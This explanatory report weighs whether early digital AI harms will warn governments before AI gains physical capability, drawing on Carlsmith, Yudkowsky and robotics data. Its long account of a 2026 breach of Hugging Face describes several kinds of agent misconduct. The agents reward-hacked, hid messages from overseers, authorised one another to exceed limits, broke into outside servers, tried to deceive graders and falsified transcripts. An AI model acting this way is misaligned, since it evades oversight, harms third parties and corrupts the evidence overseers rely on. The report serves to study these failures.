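# Early digital and social harms from AI as warnings before physical danger

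## The argument, the two replies and the terms

AI systems can write and run software, use websites, send messages and hold long conversations with people. They can do much less in the physical world, where acting at scale takes machines, materials and workers. Machines also often struggle with perception and movement that people find effortless, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI therefore expect it to cause harm through hacking, fraud and persuasion before it can do comparable harm with factories, laboratories or weapons. That order can be a reason for hope, because early harms would reveal that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and alarmed governments would regulate AI while the damage was still repairable.

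One reply is that early harms will lead to normalisation, the process by which repeated harms come to seem ordinary and stop prompting action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Researchers have since caught AI systems doing both, mostly in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They expect each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like old news by the time it happens.

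A different reply is that an AI system may build up the means of physical harm during the years when its harms are still digital, because it can use the money it steals and the followers it wins. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, lists ways such a system could turn digital success into wider power: hacking into automated infrastructure, paying people (including people willing to break the law), persuading or blackmailing them, and weakening the institutions that might respond. Carlsmith adds that seeking power is a long way from getting it, since laboratories and factories are hard to hide.

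### The terms

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event caused by AI, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act against a greater danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer by specialists and volunteers, gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but fails before doing significant harm. A possible real example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems.

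Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. A programming assistant that rewrites the tests so that its broken code passes is misaligned in a small way. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write ten thousand messages posing as a bank. Physical capability is the power to change the physical world at scale, through machines or through people who are paid, persuaded or threatened into acting. Controlling an automated factory would count, as would employing contractors who believe they work for an ordinary firm.

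The distinction between misuse and misalignment is important to the hopeful argument because a terrible event clearly caused by AI can still teach people nothing about whether AI systems do what their makers intend. If criminals use a chatbot to commit bank fraud, governments may pass new laws, but those laws will be about criminals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who makes a bioweapon with an AI's help. In their scenario, the AI companies then announce that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands and ask for permission to build a better AI for defence.

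### Where "warning shot" comes from

AISafety.info credits the first use of the term in AI safety writing to the researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), though Yudkowsky had already used the metaphor in 2017, writing of "shots across the bow". Christiano's essay describes how people might lose control of AI in a world that otherwise carries on much as usual, and in his comments beneath it he is pessimistic about warnings. He imagines developers training AI to bring about outcomes that look good to people on video. He argues that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that seeing the trouble would require engaging with facts beyond human comprehension. He thinks that if people fail, they will typically have solved enough of the problem to avoid the most overt failures, such as machines that tamper with sensors or kill people, for quite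 a long time.

Carlsmith devoted a section to the term two years later and gave it a narrower meaning. His warning shots are cases in which people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, such as lying to humans, breaking out of a contained environment, getting access to resources without permission, or manipulating the channel that delivers the system's reward. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong does not qualify. Warning shots need not harm anyone, and researchers can provoke them on purpose in a controlled setting. Carlsmith expects that researchers may well devote a lot of effort to this. He prefers early warnings because weak systems are easier to control and the world has longer to work out what the evidence means. But only a fairly sophisticated system can produce the most worrying kind, in which it behaves well during testing while planning to seek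 power after release.

Other writers define a warning shot by its effect on people. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had until then dismissed the risk. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, goes further and reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a final one by raising concern. Both definitions count an event as a warning shot only if the warning works, whereas the phrase "could lead people to act" leaves open whether anyone would act.

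Yudkowsky (2017) describes a different kind of signal, the fire alarm, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. In follow-up versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people walk out when it rings because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

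Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, because every sign would remain open to dispute. The record since then is consistent with this. People had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as thresholds, and as AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* observes, AI passed them without any wide agreement that general AI was close. In this analogy, warning shots are like smoke. They can be excellent evidence and still leave each onlooker checking how calm the others look. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to, so practice might turn even a somewhat arbitrary signal into one that people act on. This is a fair point, and it makes preparation matter more and the event itself somewhat less.

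### Who is hopeful, and about what

Optimism about warnings usually rests on the expectation that AI progress will be gradual. In a 2020 passage that Carlsmith quotes, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, signs of it should appear well before catastrophe, and people "presumably or hopefully" will not plough ahead with systems that keep failing in horrible, confusing ways. He noted that there were no examples yet. Five years later, Yudkowsky and Soares could fill a paragraph with examples, and the companies were still pressing on. The forecast of early signs has therefore done well, but the forecast of restraint has not. This is a weak test, because many of the failures happened in contrived laboratory settings.

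Christiano's hope is more modest. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports his view that people's lack of worry today does not mean they will stay unworried as human-level AI gets closer. A year earlier, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said he thought nobody would be able to send a human-level AI out to seize every computer on the internet, because "much dumber AIs" would already have taken the easy ones. He was talking about how small a lead any developer would have and drew no lesson about warnings, but in his scenario crude digital harm comes first.

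The version of the argument that depends on the order of harms most closely resembles another part of Carlsmith's report. He finds it plausible that AI failures will escalate (systems stealing money, taking control of infrastructure, manipulating people on a large scale) while people can still contain them, and that each incident will prompt wider corrections, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps previously unthinkable bans. He does not divide the failures into early digital ones and late physical ones, and he presents the sequence as a possibility that means disaster is not inevitable.

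Kokotajlo doubted that so convenient a warning would come. He saw only a narrow range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail at a takeover, and he expected systems in that range to recognise their position and wait. The best answer to him is the expected order of harms, with digital and social harms coming before physical ones. The range is narrow if ability is a single scale, but much wider if a system can excel at breaking into computers while having no way to run a power station or feed a workforce. *Preparing for a warning shot* similarly argues that the old assumption that the world would go from "seems fine" to defeat without warning looks weaker now that AI abilities have turned out so uneven. This does not answer Kokotajlo's suggestion that a capable system would wait. That depends on what the system understands about its own position, and a lack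 of physical means gives it one more reason to wait.

### The argument as a chain

The hopeful argument holds only if five claims are all true. The probability given below for each claim assumes that the earlier claims are true. The numbers are invented to show how the probabilities combine, and nobody has measured the real values.

| Link | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| A clear harm comes before AI has dangerous physical capability | 0.9 |
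| People notice it and trace it to AI (attribution) | 0.8 |
| They read it as a sign of worse to come | 0.5 |
| It brings an adequate response | 0.4 |
| The response comes in time | 0.6 |

The probabilities in the column multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 9%, though none is below 0.4. A hopeful reader can point out that there will be more than one incident. With ten independent incidents, the chance that at least one works as a warning is 1 − (1 − 0.086)¹⁰, or about 60%.

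But incidents are not independent. Three of the links depend more on the state of the world than on any one event: whether digital harm precedes physical danger, whether governments are able and willing to respond, and how much lead time there is between the first clear digital or social harms and dangerous physical capability. If each of these has the same answer for all ten incidents, the chance that all three answers are favourable is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 22%. Only the tracing and the reading then vary between incidents, and with ten attempts at 0.8 × 0.5, it is almost certain that at least one succeeds at both. The overall chance is about 21%, and even a thousand incidents could not raise it above 22%. The true figure is presumably between this and the 60%, since governments do change their minds.

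Each incident also changes the odds that a government will respond to the next one. A government that did nothing after one theft may have a bill ready for the next, or it may have learned that it could get by without acting. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares the second possibility to the Cold War, whose near misses some people cite as proof that nuclear war was never going to happen. The multiplication also leaves out the reply about money and influence, because a failed warning counts as zero even though a theft that nobody traces leaves the thief richer.

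Carlsmith's reasons for not relying on warning shots mostly concern the last two links. People may recognise a problem without solving it, and a repair may only hide the fault. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Some companies or states will also continue even when the danger is common knowledge, because they think the risk is lower or want the profit or advantage, and this puts pressure on more cautious ones to follow. Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable. He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took the matter up at the highest levels in the late 1960s, scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions remain an unsolved problem. He grants that AI harms may be more immediate and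 easier to attribute, and the hopeful argument depends on those differences.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the response may be inadequate even where everyone wants a good one, because developers retrain a misbehaving AI model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. By contrast, NASA's engineers understood every part of the Apollo 1 spacecraft, so after a fire killed its crew in 1967, they could trace the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line.

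A finer-grained test than the five links appeared in 2026, from writers who favour an immediate halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. They hold that an event has to meet eight criteria to work as a warning shot:

- Likely: the event is plausible enough that it may actually happen.
- Timely: it comes while a preventive response is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
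- Sudden: it happens fast enough for people to experience it as a moment.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what its audience had thought plausible.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more of it.
- Response availability: a well-formed policy already exists, with advocates in a position to push it.

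They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. Their aim of a halt shapes the list, most visibly the entry on backlash. Someone who would be content with compulsory testing of frontier models, or with much better computer security, would count as successes some events that they count as failures. The attribution criterion is odd because it concerns only what people believe, so an event wrongly blamed on AI would meet it. Such an event might well produce a law, but it would not be evidence of misalignment, and the law would be open to attack once the mistake came out.

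## Why digital harm may come first, and how much time that leaves

The usual reason for expecting digital harm first is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have been evolving to sense and move for so long that the brain does both superbly, without people noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seemed hard only because people were still bad at it.

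Turning this into a forecast about danger takes two further steps. The first is that if perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning, capable robots will arrive after capable software. The second is that if capable robots arrive later, dangerous robots will too. Moravec did not take the first step. In the preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he predicted four generations of general-purpose robot, each lasting a decade, starting around 2010. The first would have a lizard's sense of space and only the last would reason like a person, so machines would move competently around the world decades before they matched human reasoning. He also admitted that his 1988 forecasts had "one big exception", which was that useful household robots had failed to appear.

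The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, but AI researchers find these uninteresting and rarely discuss them. They mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, and a sample made up only of those is bound to show the paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the idea to American jobs, using the variation in people's performance at a task as a stand-in for how thoroughly evolution has optimised that ability. Because the index assumes the evolutionary explanation of the paradox, it doesn't independently test that explanation.

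Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which people once cited alongside robotics as proof of the paradox. They stopped after about 2012, when deep learning running on graphics processors made machines much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough were older than *Mind Children*. Robotics could improve just as suddenly, and Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that it won't. He is just as sceptical about AI reasoning, and describes replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research as an unsolved problem. That part of his argument has held up less well, since AI now does a good deal of the research that goes into better AI.

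The hopeful argument can hold without a law about which tasks are hard, as long as AI is well ahead at digital work today and something prevents physical capability from catching up overnight. Manufacturing is one such constraint, because a company can copy a program a million times in an afternoon, but somebody has to build, deliver, charge and repair every robot. Narayanan's own examples of slow adoption also support the argument. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Without the paradox, though, we have no basis for assuming that the gap will last for decades.

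### Digital and robotic ability in late 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI completes about half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make the tasks six to eight times as long each year.

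A second measure is the pace of research. In November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7.

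AI models are much less capable at controlling robots. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to robot arms without training it on the tasks. On real hardware, it reliably picked things up and put them down, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. In simulated tasks that required precise alignment and combined turning with sliding, it succeeded 11% of the time. In a pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), the same model put a square on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task, even after seeing ten demonstrations.

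Robots with specialised training do better at some household work. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the American company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. These are the company's own figures, and a robot that fails at nearly half of such jobs is still far from able to run a factory. But a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%, so adding that dataset accounted for most of the success, which is the sort of jump Narayanan warns about.

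Robots controlled by AI models fail for reasons other than clumsiness. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models by having them control a robot in simulated kitchens, where it had to find hidden objects, inspect them or work out how they behaved. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 24% of episodes. Three leading models were also tested on single skills with the hidden information supplied, and they succeeded 72–81% of the time. Only about a fifth of those three models' failures in the full tasks came from botched movements. More often, they stopped searching too early, leaving a drawer unopened or a cube unturned.

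This does not fit Moravec's account well, because deciding where to look is closer to reasoning than to movement. But real hardware tolerates fewer errors than a simulated kitchen. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot maker Galbot, found that Astra followed navigation instructions with 92% success but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand.

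Humanoid robots are also still scarce. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, cites a Counterpoint Research count of just over 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 so far that year. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News's *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

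These figures can't be combined to give the gap in years, because a doubling time and a success rate measure different things, and METR's measure allows for the AI failing half the time. But AI is clearly further ahead in digital work than in physical work. It is already speeding up the work of some of the world's best-paid researchers, while robots still have trouble with routine tasks that most adults do every day.

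### How much lead time is enough

Early harms are useful as warnings only if the lead time, from the first clear harms to dangerous physical capability, is long enough for a response:

lead time > time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce

Noticing a harm includes tracing it to AI. Deciding how to respond covers the political process, up to passing a law or signing an agreement. Enforcing the decision includes hiring inspectors and waiting out any delay the law sets before its duties apply.

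Suppose that, starting from the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, governments need 4 months to notice, 14 to decide and 12 to enforce. The response would then take 30 months and be complete in January 2029. These durations are invented, but they are not long by the standards of legislation.

One fast forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, who expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One of their simpler extrapolations gives September 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

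Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. December 2028 is therefore late by his estimate, so the slower case, which uses that date, looks generous.

Both dates are for a digital ability, so the example also needs an assumption about how long dangerous physical capability would take to follow.

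| Assumed delay before dangerous physical capability | Lead time if the AI researcher arrives in September 2027 | Lead time if it arrives in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 months: too short | 35 months: enough |
| 12 months | 26 months: too short | 41 months: enough |
| 24 months | 38 months: enough | 53 months: enough |

The response comes in time only if physical capability lags by more than 16 months under the fast forecast, or by just over a month under the slow one. The difficulty of robotics therefore matters most if AI research goes quickly, which is also when AI would be best able to make robotics easier.

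The deadline for a law may come before robots do. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI affects the physical world from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A law has to be in place before the earlier of the two. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Counted from November 2026, that would be 10 to 16 months after the breach, so a response that took 30 months would come far too late.

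These forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put AI progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress. They raised this to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect below 4%. The two comparisons measure different things, and the November update relies heavily on one METR report. The dates could therefore move back again, but a government that needs 30 months cannot wait for forecasters to settle on a date.

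### How AI could shorten the gap

AI that speeds up research in general could speed up robotics research too. The effect depends on how much of the work is digital. If a robotics project would take *T* years, a share *p* of that time is digital work, and AI makes this part *k* times faster, the new duration is:

*T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

A six-year project might spend three years on design, programming and simulation, then three on building and testing machines. Making the digital work ten times faster would cut the total to 3.3 years. Even infinitely fast digital work could not cut it below three years unless it also reduced the amount of building and testing required.

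*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-scale example of this. The researchers gave AI agents control of a two-armed robot without supplying the calibration or any task-specific controllers. One agent chose experiments, while another wrote programs, ran them on the robot and worked out why they failed. The agents produced working programs for seven of eight tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a towel and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The first success took between 1.5 and 45 hours, depending on the task. The finished programs ran without calling a language model, which made them several times faster than having a model decide each step.

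Skills also carried over to new tasks. In a separate comparison on eight such tasks, agents with a library of earlier skills wrote programs that succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that started from nothing. If that continued at a larger scale, each solved task would make the next one easier, and progress in robotics might start to look more like progress in software.

The same experiments show that physical tasks still slow the agents down. After ten days, the agents had no program that could plug in a network cable by itself, although a version in which GPT-6 Astra made decisions as it ran worked in 10 of 17 attempts. People sometimes helped, for example by suggesting a vision model that the agents had overlooked. When the researchers added a third agent to approve each program before it ran, the typical wait between physical trials rose from about 3 minutes to 17. A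 developer in a hurry would be tempted to drop such a check.

Even after robots learn to fold towels, companies still have to mass-produce them. A factory needs motors, batteries, metals and permits, and better code doesn't directly provide any of these. AI could plausibly take years off the development of robot skills but much less off the time needed to build robots in large numbers. The manufacturing delay is the more reliable part of the lead time, as long as the number of robots is what limits the danger.

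### Physical harm that does not wait

War is the clearest exception to the idea that digital harm comes first. Both sides in Ukraine fight with armed drones, some of which use AI to help find or follow targets, and ground robots carry supplies and sometimes weapons. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI-controlled drones are already used with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Drones can kill without the dexterity that household tasks require, so the reliability of household robots is a poor guide to when robots become dangerous.

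Soldiers still choose to launch these weapons, and other people build, arm and repair them. The deaths the weapons cause therefore provide little evidence about misalignment, and they do not show that an AI system could hold physical power on its own. But the weapons already exist, so a capable AI system would not have to invent them.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) extend that idea to civilian life in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They find that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. They warn that such machines could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary armed with AI. In their worst scenarios, a hostile state or a misaligned AI exploits a flaw that many robots share, and uses drones and vehicles to carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around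 the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services.

If they are right, physical capability could arrive suddenly. Manufacturers would build machines for years without harm, and then one intrusion would turn a large stock of them into a weapon. The lead time would end when an attacker gained control of enough sufficiently capable machines, even if no robot had improved that year.

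The threat is limited today because a hijacked robot can do only what its body and controlling software allow. As Vermeer and colleagues point out, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI, and few machines have all three. They suggest that robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and that manufacturers should leave out any strength, sensors or computing power that the job does not require. These measures would also lengthen the lead time, which therefore depends partly on policy, and governments could act before any warning comes.

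Software can also do physical damage without robots, for instance by disabling the controls of a power grid or a water plant. An attack like that starts as a digital harm and becomes a physical one, so the two categories overlap.

People are already dying in attacks by AI-assisted weapons, so not every digital harm will come before every physical one. It is still plausible that AI systems acting on their own will do clear harm through computers before they can sustain physical operations without human help. Today they depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. That dependence could weaken well before robots can do all this work, because an AI system with money could hire people who do not know they are working for an AI.

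## What the Hugging Face breach showed about misalignment

Misuse, such as bank fraud committed with a chatbot, shows what an AI system can do and how weak its safeguards are, but it is poor evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. An AI system that breaks into a company unasked is much better evidence, because a criminal's instructions can't explain the behaviour.

An unprompted break-in by an AI model is stronger evidence of misalignment than AI-assisted fraud, as some invented numbers show. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's frontier models often break limits when they get stuck. AI-assisted fraud is about equally likely whether or not this is true, so news of a fraud leaves the estimate at 50%. Now suppose an unprompted break-in is 60% likely within a year if the claim is true, and only 10% likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, such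 a break-in raises the estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. But if a company ran its tests so carelessly that a break-in was 30% likely even with generally well-behaved models, the estimate rises only to 67%. Much of the argument about the Hugging Face breach is about how likely generally well-behaved models were to break in, given how the tests were run.

The breach looked like misuse for five days. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that a system of AI agents had broken into some of its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not yet know which model was responsible, but thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model without restrictions. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test. The damage was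 the same either way, but OpenAI's internal records showed that the breach was evidence of misalignment, which an outsider who saw only Hugging Face's computers could not have known for sure.

### From a missing file to a break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on May 8, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried and failed to get online by attacking one of the few systems it could reach, a server that supplied OpenAI's research agents with software packages. Four days later, an agent that needed a different missing file worked out that other agents might be using the same server and left a note there asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message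 board.

By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the server while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a secret code. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

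OpenAI acted only after the agents' traffic knocked the server out on July 4. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and switched to a fresh installation, which happened to erase the message board. The managers in charge did not know about the board or grasp its significance, although staff had found it a week earlier. Testing resumed on July 7.

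The repair held for about a day. On July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness and started a new message board, this time hiding their messages in folder names. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It had been in training while the earlier board was active. On July 10, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.

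Between July 11 and 13, the agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its data-processing machines. They gained administrator access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of their first command, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut them out on July 13. It later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026).

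When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, OpenAI did not suspect its own models. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the company had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

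OpenAI (2026) made its admission the next day and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' scores did not improve. Within hours of starting the new message board, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to check whether they had obtained each code in the intended way. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes on the first night.

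### Four patterns in the agents' behaviour

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to the breach: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the designers of a task did not intend. A decade ago, OpenAI gave the example of a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. Newer cases are more sophisticated. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so it made this kind of cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed the records of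 one training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on.

Companies deliberately train agents to be persistent, since an agent that gives up easily is of little use on a long job. The research model rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to find and use the message board. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that won't stop working on an impossible task eventually runs out of honest approaches and has only dishonest ones left to try.

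The unauthorised communication probably grew out of another useful skill. OpenAI trains models to divide large jobs among several agents, which talk to each other through an official tool. Some of them learned to communicate without the tool by leaving notes on any system they shared. In the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

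The last pattern undid some of the restraint that individual agents showed. One agent considering running code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, though no human had authorised anything. Other agents left the board, and the group sometimes kept to odd limits. For example, agents breaking into a company's servers decided not to send a polite email to a dataset's owner because one of them objected that it would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access).

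OpenAI's report attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may well have been rare, but the company's own review found that reward hacking and serious unauthorised communication increased during ordinary training. OpenAI also wants its models to be persistent and work well together. Although it repaired a server in two days in July, it cannot simply remove these traits, because they make its product worth buying.

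### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, who published their findings on August 26, the same day as the company's own report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

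An estimated 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and an estimated 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. But of 533 agents active there as the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

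The investigators agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour. They cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. The investigators and OpenAI differ more on motive. In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's August account also says that ideas about the scorer led the agents to persist.

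A model that learns to fool scorers is more worrying than one that steals the answers to a single test. It could spoil any test that relies on a scorer, including those that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Some agents also put the group ahead of their own scores, agreeing to experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks because the results would help the others. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. They say training in collaboration could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

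The agents understood the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

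The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents succeeded in tampering with their records. Agents put a lot of work into falsifying their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. These were small trials, such as making a command that should have displayed one word appear to display another. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different records. If the records are the same, the agents had begun to corrupt the evidence people would use to catch them, although their reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and shows very little sign of plans to deceive people.

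The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The figures for the agents' motives are therefore provisional, but those for participation are firmer because the investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

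### Loss of control or poor isolation

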